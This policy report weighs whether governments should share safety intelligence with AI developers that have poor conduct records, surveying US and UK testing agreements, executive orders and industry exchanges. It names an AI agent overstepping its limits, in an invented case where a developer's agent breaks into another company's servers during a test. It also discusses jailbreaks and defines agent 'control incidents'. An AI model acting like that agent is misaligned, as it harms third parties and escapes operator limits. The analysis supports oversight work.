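# Whether governments should share safety-relevant information with AI developers that have poor conduct records

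## How governments and AI developers exchange safety information

Governments and the companies that build advanced AI models know different things about the dangers of those models. A government may know which foreign group is trying to steal a model, or what its own testers found when they asked the model for help with a weapon. The company knows how the model behaves, who has tried to misuse it and what went wrong in the laboratory. In the United States and Britain, the two sides share some of this knowledge, mostly voluntarily, through testing agreements, security partnerships and industry bodies, nearly all of which date from 2023 or later. A developer's conduct record is the documented history of how it has handled safety, security, its commitments and its dealings with authorities. Some of the companies have poor records, which may include leaks, late incident reports or broken promises.

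In a hypothetical case, analysts at the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, learn that a criminal group has bypassed the safeguards of a widely used model and is using it to write attack code against hospital networks. The developer could probably fix the flaw within days if it knew the method. Four months earlier, the same developer discovered that one of its AI agents had broken into another company's servers during a test. It did not disclose the break-in, and officials learned of it from the victim. The NSA must now decide whether to warn the developer, how much to tell it and whether to ask for anything in return. The developer's past conduct does not change the threat to the hospitals. But a warning may reveal how the agency got its information, and it would go to people who recently withheld safety information themselves.

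### What there is to share

Safety-relevant information helps its holder prevent or reduce harm from an AI system, or from an attack on one. In the hospital case, it is threat intelligence, which is information about who is attacking or misusing systems, how they do it, and how defenders can detect it. Another kind is an evaluation result, which is what a test of a model found. Testers usually guard the questions and methods behind a result more closely than the result, because a developer that had the questions could train a model to pass. Governments also have knowledge of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, much of it classified, that lets them judge whether a model's answer is dangerous or only sounds dangerous.

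The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models), sorts safety information into three categories in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). The first is vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards) and poisoned training data. The second is threats, such as the identity of attackers and the routes they use. The third is "capabilities of concern", which include help with weapons of mass destruction, offensive hacking and a model's ability to act on its own. Governments and companies could both hold useful information in any of these categories.

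Information therefore moves both ways. The return flow is what a developer gives the government in exchange for what it receives. In the hospital case, for example, the NSA might offer the attackers' method and ask for the developer's logs of the attackers' accounts. In the arrangements that the US government has described publicly, though, the flow from companies to government is much better specified. Officials have written a good deal about how companies may hand over models for testing, but rather little about what the government gives them.

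### Sharing, reporting and responding

The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes information sharing from incident reporting and incident response, though people in the field often use "information sharing" for any message about risk between a company and an agency. Information sharing in the Forum's sense is ongoing, usually voluntary, and goes in several directions; the participants hope to learn of a danger before it does harm. In incident reporting, a company tells an authority about a particular event that meets a definition, generally because a law or an agreement requires it to. Incident response means containing an incident and recovering from it, often urgently. The developer's own staff lead the response, and government agencies help in serious cases.

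The invented case involves all three activities. In the spring, the developer failed at incident reporting by concealing a break-in. A warning from the NSA would be information sharing, and if the attack on the hospitals has already begun, it would also be the first step of a response. An official who withholds the warning because of the concealed break-in is letting a failure in one activity decide what happens in another, which may be justified but needs an argument.

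The Forum advises keeping information sharing separate from mandatory reporting. It argues that companies will say less in a sharing forum if what they say there can trigger a duty to report, and that sharing quickly loses value once participants fear penalties, lawsuits or loss of competitive position. The argument is plausible, but the Forum's members would be subject to the reporting duties and have an obvious interest in keeping them narrow.

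US federal agencies have so far requested, but not required, reports of incidents in which an AI agent escapes control. On October 16, 2026, the NSA, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for companies that train and test AI agents. According to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the agencies define a control incident as significant uninstructed action by an agent that compromises the limits its operator has set. A near-miss is an event that stopped short of that but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of it. If an outsider uses a planted prompt to trick the agent into such an action, the agencies count the action as instructed, so the event falls outside the definition.

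According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, developers should voluntarily share details of control incidents and near-misses with NIST's AI center and the NSA, and should meet any legal duties that apply, such as reporting cybersecurity incidents to CISA. Anyone who reads a developer's conduct record therefore needs to know whether a developer that "hid an incident" broke the law or declined a voluntary request.

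### Testing agreements

The oldest American channel is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models. Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements with its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, in August 2024. In May 2026 CAISI renegotiated those agreements and added Google, Microsoft and xAI. The Washington Examiner reported in *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026) that, under the agreements, officials examine new models before public release for cybersecurity risks, misuse and wider dangers to national security.

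Some of the testing is classified, which helps when a developer has a poor conduct record. A tester with secret knowledge of nerve agents, for example, can use it to test the model, and the developer can then learn that the model failed, and perhaps roughly where, without being given that knowledge or the test questions.

CAISI is small and unsettled. According to the Associated Press report *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), it has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The government hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days; his successor resigned after a few months, and in November the center still had no permanent head. It has also changed its name to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in line with President Trump's preferred term for AI. Two former officials told the Associated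 Press that the White House had recently asked staff to report to it informally.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular models perform. When it published them, a developer without an agreement could still read about other companies' models. Now a developer learns from CAISI's testing only what the center chooses to tell it privately, so a company that the center leaves out misses more information than before.

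Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests AI models, began work in 2023 and also depends on developers' cooperation. It has tested models from the leading American companies before release, in some cases jointly with its US counterpart. The British government signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025 and later with Google DeepMind. These memoranda are statements of intent, and a developer that stopped cooperating would break no law.

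### The executive order of June 2, 2026

By spring 2026, AI models had become good enough at finding and exploiting software flaws to alarm the White House. On June 2, Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), an executive order that created two new channels.

One channel is a voluntary framework for testing models before release. A developer may ask the government whether a model qualifies as a "covered frontier model", which the director of the NSA decides using a classified benchmark. If it qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" get the model. An earlier draft of the order set this limit at 90 days. The order expressly states that it does not authorize any mandatory license or clearance.

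The framework's benchmark measures only cyber capabilities, so the framework is narrower than the phrase "frontier model" suggests. A model that was unusually helpful to someone making a pathogen, but only ordinary at hacking, would not meet the threshold. Former White House adviser David Sacks described an even stricter threshold, writing that the framework would cover only models that are a "meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities", and not each new version of an existing one, according to Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026).

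The order mainly protects information that developers share with the government. Government access to a model is subject to requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. The only provision for sharing in the other direction is that agencies are to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The order does not specify what a developer may do with an assessment or how it must store one.

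The agencies had 60 days to finish the framework and roughly met the deadline. In early August an official said that the framework was final, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. It was still unpublished on September 10, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. By then the large companies had seen it but most open-source developers had not, Stan (2026) wrote in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*.

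The White House also told leading developers in August that the testing program would exclude open-weight models, whose internal parameters anyone can download, according to the ExecutiveGov article *Tim Kosiba*. Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said late that month that the agency was discussing testing with several companies. He did not name them or confirm that any had yet given the NSA an unreleased model.

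The order's other channel is a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. The Treasury had 30 days to form it, and the White House launched it on July 14 under the name Gold Eagle. AI tools now find flaws in ordinary software faster than anyone can fix them, and several organizations may be investigating the same flaw at once. According to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, Gold Eagle collects reports, checks that the flaws are real and removes duplicates. It then uses a disclosure platform run by Carnegie Mellon University to send the reports to people who can write a patch.

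Officials declined to identify the companies in the clearinghouse, Gold (2026) reported in *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*. The national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, said they include developers of open-source AI models, according to Reuters' *US to launch AI and cybersecurity coordination group, White House says*. A company can therefore take part even if its models are too open for the testing framework.

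Gold Eagle would do little for the official in the hospital case, because it handles flaws that AI has found in other people's software, and the NSA's problem is a flaw in the AI's own safeguards. The hospitals might benefit if the attack code exploits a bug that a vendor can patch.

### The national security memorandum of June 5, 2026

A warning like the NSA's fits much better under NSPM-11, the White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), a memorandum that Trump signed three days after the order. Most of it concerns how the armed forces and intelligence agencies buy and use AI, but section 4(c) gives the Departments of War and Energy, the director of national intelligence and the NSA 120 days to develop partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to help secure the most advanced American AI.

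The partnerships may include threat intelligence, joint red-teaming (exercises in which testers play the attacker), help with vetting personnel, joint security research and better protection of data centers. Companies may also receive the kind of technical support the government gives defense contractors. All of this is optional for both sides. The paragraph does not create the kind of permanent center that some proposals would, where cleared company staff could read classified reports.

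The 120 days ended on October 3, 2026. The agencies do not appear to have published a list of partners or any terms, and the memorandum did not require them to. The visible changes are organizational. The NSA planned a new AI mission center, due to be fully operational in January 2027, and the CIA opened an Office of Corporate Partnerships that has dealt with Amazon, Google, Dell and SpaceX, according to ExecutiveBiz's *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI*. These changes help the agencies buy AI at least as much as they help protect the companies that make it.

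The government made one piece of threat intelligence public. Section 4(c) mentions "malicious distillation", in which a rival trains its own model on the outputs of a better one. In September the NSA, the FBI and CISA published an advisory about it that named six Chinese companies. ExecutiveGov's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of China AI Distillation Campaigns* lists the advisory's contents, including how developers can recognize such a campaign and what they can do against it. Any developer could read the advisory, whatever its record, so the agencies did not have to decide which developers should receive it.

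Another arrangement, a safety accord between the White House and six AI companies, may eventually produce evidence about developers' conduct. The companies signed it on September 29, 2026, and it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Officials met the signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) on December 3, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of December and to aim to have a board committee review compliance by the end of January 2027. If agencies can see the auditors' findings, they will have firmer evidence than press reports for judging a developer.

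The US government now deals with AI companies partly through a Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced in October. The Hindustan Times reported in *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* that its leaders include the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. The commission enforces consumer protection law, which may make companies reluctant to tell the Force about embarrassing incidents.

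### The exchange among companies

Developers also share safety information with one another. In March 2025, the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement to exchange information in the three categories described above. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have taken part so far. The Forum designed the exchange with legal safeguards to protect intellectual property and prevent antitrust violations.

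The most useful feature of the Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing arrangement for governments may be its limits on what recipients can do with shared information. The Forum lists nine permitted uses, including threat detection, incident response, model evaluations, safeguards and safety research. Several include the words "for safety and security purposes only" or similar wording. A member that learns of a rival's jailbreak may use it to strengthen its own defenses and to generate training data that closes a known safety gap, but not to make its product more capable in general. The US executive order sets no comparable limits on how developers use the assessments that agencies give them.

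The Forum says the first year led to concrete security improvements at member companies, but it gives no figures or examples, so the size of the benefit is hard to judge. It is also exploring ways to share information with governments. If it does, a government warning could reach six developers through a single channel, and an agency that wanted to exclude one of them would have to ask the Forum to do so or bypass the Forum.

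### What the rules require of a recipient's past conduct

Almost nothing in the public texts tells an official to look at a developer's record before sharing.

| Channel | Known participants | Public rule on past conduct |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI testing agreements | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI | None known; the full agreements do not appear to be public |
| AISI arrangements | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and others | None known |
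| Testing framework under the June 2 order | Not disclosed | None in the order; framework unpublished as of September 10, 2026 |
| Gold Eagle clearinghouse | Not disclosed | None in the order |
| Partnerships under NSPM-11 | Not disclosed | The company must be "willing" |
| Frontier Model Forum exchange | Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | A commitment to safety as a condition of membership |

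The Frontier Model Forum comes closest to screening companies before they join. When Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, they opened membership to companies that could demonstrate a strong commitment to the safety of frontier models. This standard is loose, and the founders judged for themselves whether they met it.

The law firm A&O Shearman's *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* identifies a related gap in the order, which contains no criteria for choosing trusted partners. These partners are organizations that get early use of a powerful model, such as banks or utilities that want to find their own weak spots, so the missing criteria concern access to models and not, strictly, government secrets. But the order also has no criteria for who may join the clearinghouse, and its only guidance on who should receive an assessment is "as appropriate".

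NSPM-11 contains one conduct test. Section 3(b) requires agencies, as far as the law permits, to end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" at odds with the policies in section 2. Those policies mostly describe what makes a good supplier to the military and the intelligence agencies. A supplier must not be able to switch off or degrade a system that soldiers depend on, and its AI must not censor speech, embed ideological bias or conduct unlawful surveillance. Section 2 also calls for AI that is reliable and controllable, and a lawyer could perhaps argue that a company that kept concealing control failures had violated this policy. But one hidden break-in would hardly count as a repeated pattern, and the test does not apply to developers that have no contracts with these agencies.

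The head of an agency may waive section 3(b) for up to a year where national security requires the relationship with a company. The memorandum lists threat intelligence sharing and testing arrangements as possible reasons. A waiver requires closer oversight and measures to reduce risk, and the agency head must report it in writing to two of the president's advisers within 30 days. The waiver is evidently meant to cover cases where the government has cancelled a company's contracts over a dispute but still wants to exchange warnings with it, and the agency decides whether to grant one.

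Officials can use this kind of discretion against a developer as easily as for it. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organization, warned that the order's trusted-partner provision could "open the door to potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration (quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*). By then, the Defense Department had labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk, and Anthropic had sued. Under either text, the NSA official in the hospital case could warn the developer or refuse to, and could cite the concealed break-in as the reason for refusing even if the real reason were a political quarrel.

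## The arguments for sharing and for withholding

The rules do not settle the hospital case, so the NSA official needs other reasons to decide whether to share. Several research organizations have argued that the government should give AI developers more intelligence and expertise, but they write mostly about the industry as a whole, not about companies with poor records. Nobody appears to have published a full case for withholding safety-relevant information from a developer because of its conduct, so anyone weighing that case has to piece most of it together from worries raised about related questions.

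### Karnofsky on selective information sharing

A version of this dilemma predates nearly all of the current channels. In *Racing through a minefield* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, who then co-led the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, compared the developers of very powerful AI to people racing through a minefield, where each wants to be ahead and a single mine could endanger them all. He divided the developers into the cautious, who take seriously the danger that an AI system will pursue goals its makers never intended, and the incautious, who mostly do not.

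He recommended that cautious companies and governments practice "selective information sharing". They would widely share technical insights about reducing the danger, show only some people what the newest systems can do, and give nobody the code or the weights (a model's internal parameters) that would let a thief run a dangerous system.

Demonstrations of a system's abilities need careful handling. They may persuade people that the danger is real, but an impressive one may also spur an incautious developer to race harder and show it which abilities to aim for. Karnofsky thinks insights about security holes and the causes of misbehavior are safer to share, since they may lead even an incautious developer to patch the holes and change how it trains its models. He therefore doesn't see a recipient's carelessness as a reason to withhold everything. He concedes that the categories overlap, because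 the same finding may help both to make a system safe and to build it, and he expects early attempts at selective sharing to be clumsy.

Karnofsky mostly imagines a leading AI company and a hypothetical international agency, rather than intelligence agencies, and he assumes that both mean well and trust each other. He leaves open how they would decide who counts as cautious enough. A conduct record is an imperfect test of caution in his sense, which is an attitude toward one danger. A company can worry sincerely about runaway AI and still report its incidents late.

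### Who benefits from the information

The simplest argument for warning the developer is that a warning would make the hospitals' patients safer, and they had nothing to do with the concealed break-in. A public agency ought to protect people when it can do so without giving up much, so the NSA should send the warning whatever it thinks of the company. This argument is a reconstruction, and no one has published it in this form, although CSET, a Georgetown University center that studies security and technology, also defends sharing mainly as a way to protect the country.

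However, the warning may harm other outsiders. If the developer handles it carelessly, the attackers may learn that the NSA is watching them, and the agency may lose a source that would have helped protect the next group of hospitals. The agency may also have another way to help the patients, such as telling the hospitals directly, though the hospitals cannot repair the model. An official who accepts the argument still has to compare these effects for each item of information, but can no longer decide whether to share it based on what the company deserves.

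A poor safety record may be a reason to share. A careless developer has probably found and fixed fewer of its own flaws than a careful one, so the same information is likely to prevent more harm there. *On closed-door AI safety research* argues that when companies keep their safety research to themselves, other companies may go on building more capable systems without it. The same could happen when a government withholds a finding.

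A mathematical model that Robert Trager and four colleagues set out in 2022 gives this argument some support. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains the model. Each company chooses how much performance to seek, and more performance brings more risk. New safety knowledge lowers the risk at any given level of performance, but competing companies may offset the gain by building more capable and riskier systems, which economists call risk compensation.

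One argument for sharing is that safety knowledge may do the most good at the companies that care least about safety. Suppose two rivals each accept a 4% chance of disaster, and a new safeguard would cut it to 2% (the numbers are invented). Either could then raise performance until the chance is 4% again, which would give the other a reason to follow. A company that cares nothing for safety is already pushing performance about as far as it practically can, so it has no room to push further, and the safeguard lowers the risk.

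The arguments for sharing assume that the company will use what it learns, but a careless company may not. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* describes two situations. In one, the developer is worried about AI risk but is in a hurry, perhaps because a competitor is close behind. Better safety methods help such a developer almost automatically. In the other, the developer gives the risk little weight and acts only as far as its staff, regulators or other people can push it. If it acts mainly to satisfy them, it may adopt whatever measures look good to them, including some that do little to improve safety.

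The official in the hospital case therefore needs to know why the developer was careless. A company with too few security engineers might fix the jailbreak the same afternoon, while one that hid a break-in to protect a product launch might sit on the warning for the same reason. It also matters how many resources the fix needs. Redwood Research thinks it reasonably likely that a few people inside AI companies will be an important source of safety by putting in place measures that need few resources, and a single jailbreak usually takes few resources to close.

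### What the government gets in return

Sharing information helps the government learn about a company, because companies are more likely to be open with an agency that has something to offer. The most capable models may spend months inside a company before anyone outside sees them, and officials cannot respond to dangers they do not know about. Regular contact also gives officials chances to press for changes.

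*Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024) argues that governments need continuing knowledge of the most advanced models, and access to them, to decide when to take extraordinary measures to secure them. A 2025 opinion article in The Cipher Brief, *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, adds that Chinese hackers could come to know more about unreleased American models than American leaders do.

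*Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) contains the most detailed plan for an exchange. Rebecca Hersman, a former Pentagon official now at the research organization GovAI, proposes an AI Threat Fusion Center where company and government staff with security clearances would exchange classified intelligence, starting with biological threats. Agencies would tell companies how hostile groups seek weapons, so that the companies could design safeguards against real behavior. Companies would report suspicious patterns of use, dangerous prompts and answers, and findings about what their models can do, but would not share proprietary information or logs that identify users. Hersman wrote a month after the government had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, and she argued for responding to the resulting distrust with closer ties between government and companies rather than more barriers.

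*After Mythos*, a 2026 playbook from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, also recommends a federal hub for AI risk information, mainly to connect government agencies with one another. Starks (2026), in *National cyber director*, reported that one official, Sean Cairncross, made a general case for deeper collaboration with industry and warned against overregulation.

A company in regular contact with officials still chooses what to show them. The developer in the hospital case said nothing about its break-in, and a friendlier relationship might only have made officials slower to suspect one. Zelikow and colleagues write that companies should not grade their own homework and that governments must be able to run independent evaluations. It is even harder to show that contact gives officials influence over the company. An official who values the contact will hesitate to threaten to end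 it, and the company will probably notice.

A related argument for sharing is that a company the government has cut off may stop sending voluntary incident reports, because it gets nothing in return and still risks bad publicity or an investigation. Officials would then not learn about dangers that only the company can see. Companies do sometimes have useful warnings. Amazon told the White House in June 2026 about a jailbreak in Anthropic's Fable 5, according to the Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026).

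Nobody seems to have published this as a reason to keep sharing with a badly behaved company, but its parts have been published. Hersman insists on reciprocity. She wants firewalls to keep shared data out of punitive regulatory action and law enforcement, and a safe harbor for companies that take part in good faith. She also notes that export control law can already make it safer for a company to stay silent, because passing on weapons-related findings may expose it to civil penalties or criminal charges.

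A developer that already hides its incidents has few reports to withdraw in retaliation, so the government would lose little reporting by withholding information from it. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, expects the existing voluntary commitments to share information to prove insufficient as companies have more to lose from openness. If that is right, a government that shares intelligence in exchange for reports will receive fewer of them anyway. Congress could instead require companies to disclose critical information and protect whistleblowers, as CSET suggests. A developer could not then lawfully retaliate by withholding information the law covered.

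### Stolen models

CSET's central argument is that national security agencies should share their intelligence and long experience of cybersecurity with AI companies, which lack both. It reasons that the Chinese state could steal the most advanced American models as they are now protected, and that a thief with the weights could rapidly adapt a model to its own ends. This argument does not depend on what the developer reports or deserves. A theft would harm the company, but it would also endanger anyone the thief used the model against.

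Sharing is somewhat urgent because CSET thinks it could take years to create even the option of protecting some weights from state-level attackers, given the huge numbers of untrusted people who use the models every day. It wants the NSA and CAISI to start exploring how to do this. Meanwhile, agencies can pass on threat intelligence and good security practices. CSET accepts that agencies may have to withhold intelligence that would expose classified sources or methods, and suggests that they instead share what they have learned from running secure facilities.

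CSET does not discuss developers with poor records, but its reasoning applies to them, perhaps more strongly. The Cipher Brief comes close to making this point. It cites the 2023 compromise of OpenAI's internal messaging system and the 2024 charges against a former Google employee over AI trade secrets as signs that security is hard and companies need help. It also reports that some experts think commercial security products cannot currently protect an internet-connected system from a hostile state. If those experts are right, a breach by a foreign intelligence service is weak evidence that the victim was careless.

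A company that cannot protect its models may not be able to protect intelligence that a government shares with it. Thieves copying the weights might read the NSA's warning on the same compromised system. Help with security practices avoids most of this danger, since a thief gains little from learning that a company has been advised to separate its networks. But if the company had spent too little on security, the public would be paying for part of the shortfall. The case for sharing information to prevent theft is much weaker for a developer that publishes its weights, because nobody needs to steal them after release.

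### Leaks and faster development

The simplest argument for withholding is that the recipient may leak the information. Intelligence often loses its value when its target learns of it, and a leak may expose the person or device that supplied it. A company that has failed to keep secrets before is more likely than others to fail again, so the agency should give it less information, or none. In the hospital case, attackers who learned that the NSA knew their method could switch to another and look for the source.

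Supporters of sharing accept part of this argument. Hersman writes that it would be neither realistic nor appropriate to spread sensitive information widely inside frontier AI companies, especially where non-US citizens work. But she applies this limit to the whole industry. The argument that governments should refuse to share with a particular company because it has leaked before is a reconstruction, though few security officers would find it strange.

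An agency can reduce the risk of a leak without excluding the company. It can brief two engineers with clearances, or write a less classified version that describes the flaw but not how anyone found it. Hersman recommends both methods, and also wants agencies to lower the classification of intelligence as it ages. The kind of misconduct matters as well. Concealing a break-in shows that a developer is dishonest with the authorities, but not that it leaks information.

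Karnofsky worries that safety information may also help a developer build more capable models, and a careless developer is more likely to use it that way. For example, an evaluation result that shows where a model fell just short of a dangerous skill may also show its developer what to improve. If this is right, agencies should withhold such information from developers that would misuse it.

Risk compensation, in which a company responds to even a pure safety improvement by pursuing more performance, is a poor reason to withhold information from the most careless companies in particular, because in the model that Modeling Cooperation describes, it happens chiefly at companies that care somewhat about safety. Total risk can rise after a safety improvement in the model, but only under restrictive assumptions, and Modeling Cooperation calls that outcome highly unlikely in practice. The case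 for withholding is stronger if safety knowledge also helps researchers raise the limit on performance, because even a reckless company can then speed up somewhat.

*Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* counters that sharing information about what existing AI systems can do significantly reduces the risks from powerful AI, even though it may attract more investment to the field. The claim covers test tasks, results for particular AI agents, and even small design improvements that are hard to separate from those results. But it concerns openness in general, so someone could accept it and still want to exclude a few reckless companies. Most threat intelligence would do little to advance capabilities anyway. The developer in the hospital case would learn how criminals got past its safeguards, which would hardly help it train a more capable model.

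### Rewards for bad conduct

Most arguments for withholding treat a developer's conduct record as evidence of what it will do with the information. Another argument is that withholding would give developers a reason to behave better in the future. Companies want government intelligence, and if they receive it however they behave, they have less reason to behave well. A company that spent money on security and reported its failures also gets no more than one that did neither. On this view, the government should therefore share intelligence only with companies that have good records. This argument is a reconstruction, and no one appears to have defended it in print, although many people would probably give it first if asked about the hospital case.

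Its first premise is sound enough. CSET quotes AI companies asking the president to "streamline industry engagement with national security departments and agencies".

Withholding safety information is a weak punishment because a company cannot respond to a loss it does not know about. If the NSA silently withholds a classified warning, the developer never finds out that there was one. Withholding can teach developers to behave better only if the agency has announced in advance which conduct will make a company lose access and how it can regain it. Even then, the first people to suffer would be patients at hospitals that use the developer's systems. Fines and lost contracts would hurt the company more directly.

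A policy that cuts off a company's access whenever officials learn of an incident could also encourage companies to hide incidents. An agency could reduce this problem by withholding information only from companies that conceal incidents rather than report them promptly. The developer in the hospital case would still lose access under that rule.

### Credibility, dependence and competition

Dealing with the government may lead people to trust a careless developer more than they should. Customers and investors may take official contact as a sign of approval, and companies have good reason to advertise it. If so, officials should avoid contact with such developers. Nobody seems to have published this as an argument against sharing, but there is some evidence for its premises.

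When CAISI announced new testing agreements in May 2026, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer publicly praised the center's "technical, scientific and national security expertise", according to *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models* (Gold, 2026). CSET lists a related kind of reassurance as a benefit of developing best practices with the industry. The government could shield American companies from foreign regulation by arguing abroad that they are already working toward safety. The practices could also help courts decide whether a company took reasonable care. A company with a poor record would receive both benefits without having earned them.

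Sharing information lends a developer credibility only if the contact is public. Most threat intelligence is confidential, and a private call from the NSA will not improve a developer's reputation with customers. The concern about credibility is stronger for signing ceremonies and joint announcements, and officials can deal with much of it by forbidding the developer to advertise the contact.

Officials may also come to depend on the company. Gold quotes Jessica Ji, an analyst at CSET, who said that CAISI does not have the staff or computing power that large technology companies have for rigorous testing. Ji thought that the new partnerships could help by providing more resources. But an agency that accepts such help may find it hard to do without, and may be slow to criticize the company that provides it. So an agency should avoid close ties with a company that it may one day have to punish.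 In the June 5 memorandum, the White House blames previous administrations for "dangerous dependencies on single vendors". That passage is about buying AI, and applying it to information sharing is this report's inference.

The NSA could become dependent on a developer if it came to rely on information the developer sent back, such as logs used to track criminal groups, but sending the developer a warning does not create that dependence. Excluding developers with poor records might even make dependence worse, since an agency that dealt only with the best-behaved companies would have fewer sources and would need each of them more. Zelikow and colleagues propose a surer remedy, which is for governments to build up their own capacity to evaluate the most dangerous risks.

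The last argument for withholding is about competition. Private warnings help a company avoid breaches and fix its products, but an agency cannot warn everyone. Since a government should not favor some competitors over others, the argument goes, it should not give private help to a chosen few. The Stimson Center makes a similar argument about access to models, saying that restricting the most capable ones to selected organizations concentrates power in a few companies and agencies. It does not extend this argument to intelligence, so that step is also a reconstruction. Hersman notes that antitrust concerns arise when leading AI companies appear to pool information for their own benefit, but thinks a formal body with clear rules could reduce them.

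An agency that shares safety information only with well-behaved developers is also choosing among competitors, which is a problem for anyone who wants to exclude the badly behaved ones. On this argument, agencies should publish what they safely can and send the rest to every affected developer at about the same time. Equal treatment matters less when a warning concerns only one company's product. But a jailbreak that works on one model often works on others with small changes, so the NSA would have to consider who else needs to know about the method used against the hospitals.

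### Disagreements about facts

Much of the dispute is about predictions, and the easiest to check is probably whether a careless developer will act on a warning. The NSA could tell the developer about the jailbreak and try it again a week later. An agency with doubts about a company could first share information that would do little damage if it leaked, and see what the company does with it.

It is hard to tell whether withholding information changes a company's behavior, and nobody appears to have measured this for AI developers. A company that lost access and then improved might have been responding to a lawsuit or to worried customers. According to Redwood Research's account of outside pressure, a company under pressure may work on whatever the people pressing it can see, so an agency that restored access after a run of prompt reports might be rewarding better paperwork rather than safer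 conduct. Other dangerous industries offer some evidence about engagement and exclusion, but their companies needed different things from the government, so the evidence may not apply to AI developers.

The threat of being excluded from information sharing probably influences some developers more than others. A small developer with no threat analysts might change its conduct considerably to receive warnings. A large one sees attacks on its own systems every day and might hardly notice the loss of most government reports. The threat may therefore be weakest against the companies whose mistakes would do the most damage. Classified knowledge of weapons is a possible exception, because even the largest company cannot lawfully gather it on its own.

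It is also unknown whether developers that lose access would stop reporting. The agencies began asking for voluntary reports only in October 2026, so there is almost no record yet of how much cooperative companies report, let alone companies that resent losing access.

### Disagreements about values

Agreement on all these facts would not end the dispute. Suppose everyone accepted that staying silent about the jailbreak, under an announced policy, would push developers to report promptly and so prevent more attacks over the next few years than it allowed now. One official would stay silent because fewer people would suffer in total. Another would send the warning anyway, because a public body should not leave patients exposed to an attack in order to change a company's behavior. Even setting aside any legal duty to warn, they disagree about what a government may do to the people it is supposed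 to protect.

The official who would send the warning could, without contradiction, withhold a different one to protect a source. The danger to the patients would then be an unwanted side effect, and the official would be glad if someone else protected them. But withholding a warning to punish the developer works only if the developer suffers for missing it, and it suffers mostly through what happens to its users. If someone else protected the hospitals, the punishment would lose much of its force. Moral philosophers have long distinguished between harm as a side effect and harm as a means, and many people who can accept the first reject the second. These people may still want the developer punished, and the NSA could send the warning while other agencies investigated the concealment.

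People who favor withholding have moral reasons too. Some would say the government owes something to the companies that reported their failures and took the criticism, and that it betrays them if it treats a company that lied just as well. Others may hold that officials should not work with a company that has deceived them, even if doing so would do some good.

Officials might also abuse the power to choose which developers receive safety information. The Stimson Center warns that a government can use safety tools such as model reviews and export controls to discipline companies it considers noncompliant, and a conduct test for sharing would give officials another such tool. People who fear this abuse may prefer a rule that the government warns every developer, even while admitting that a wise official with discretion would sometimes make better decisions.

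## Judging a developer's record

To take a developer's record into account, an official has to turn many news stories, lawsuits and company statements into a judgment that helps with one decision. For the hospital warning, the official has to judge whether the developer will keep the information secret, use it only for safety, act on it, and tell the agency the truth about what happened next. Whether the developer is a good company is too broad a question to help with that decision.

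A government can list the known events, sort them by kind of conduct, check how good the evidence is for each, and then answer the four questions separately. A single overall grade would be less useful because the four answers may differ.

### Five kinds of conduct

Weak security and past leaks are the best evidence of whether a developer will keep information secret. A company that left internal documents on an open server last year may do the same with a government warning. A breach through a shared password counts more against a company than a theft by a hostile state, so an official should ask how the intruder got in and how long the company took to notice.

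Late or false incident reports suggest that a company will not be truthful later. If it hid a break-in, it may also hide the loss of a government document, and the agency that shared the document would go on relying on a source that the attackers had already identified. Knowingly false reports are worse than late ones, which may result from confusion, cautious lawyers or poor monitoring rather than an intent to deceive.

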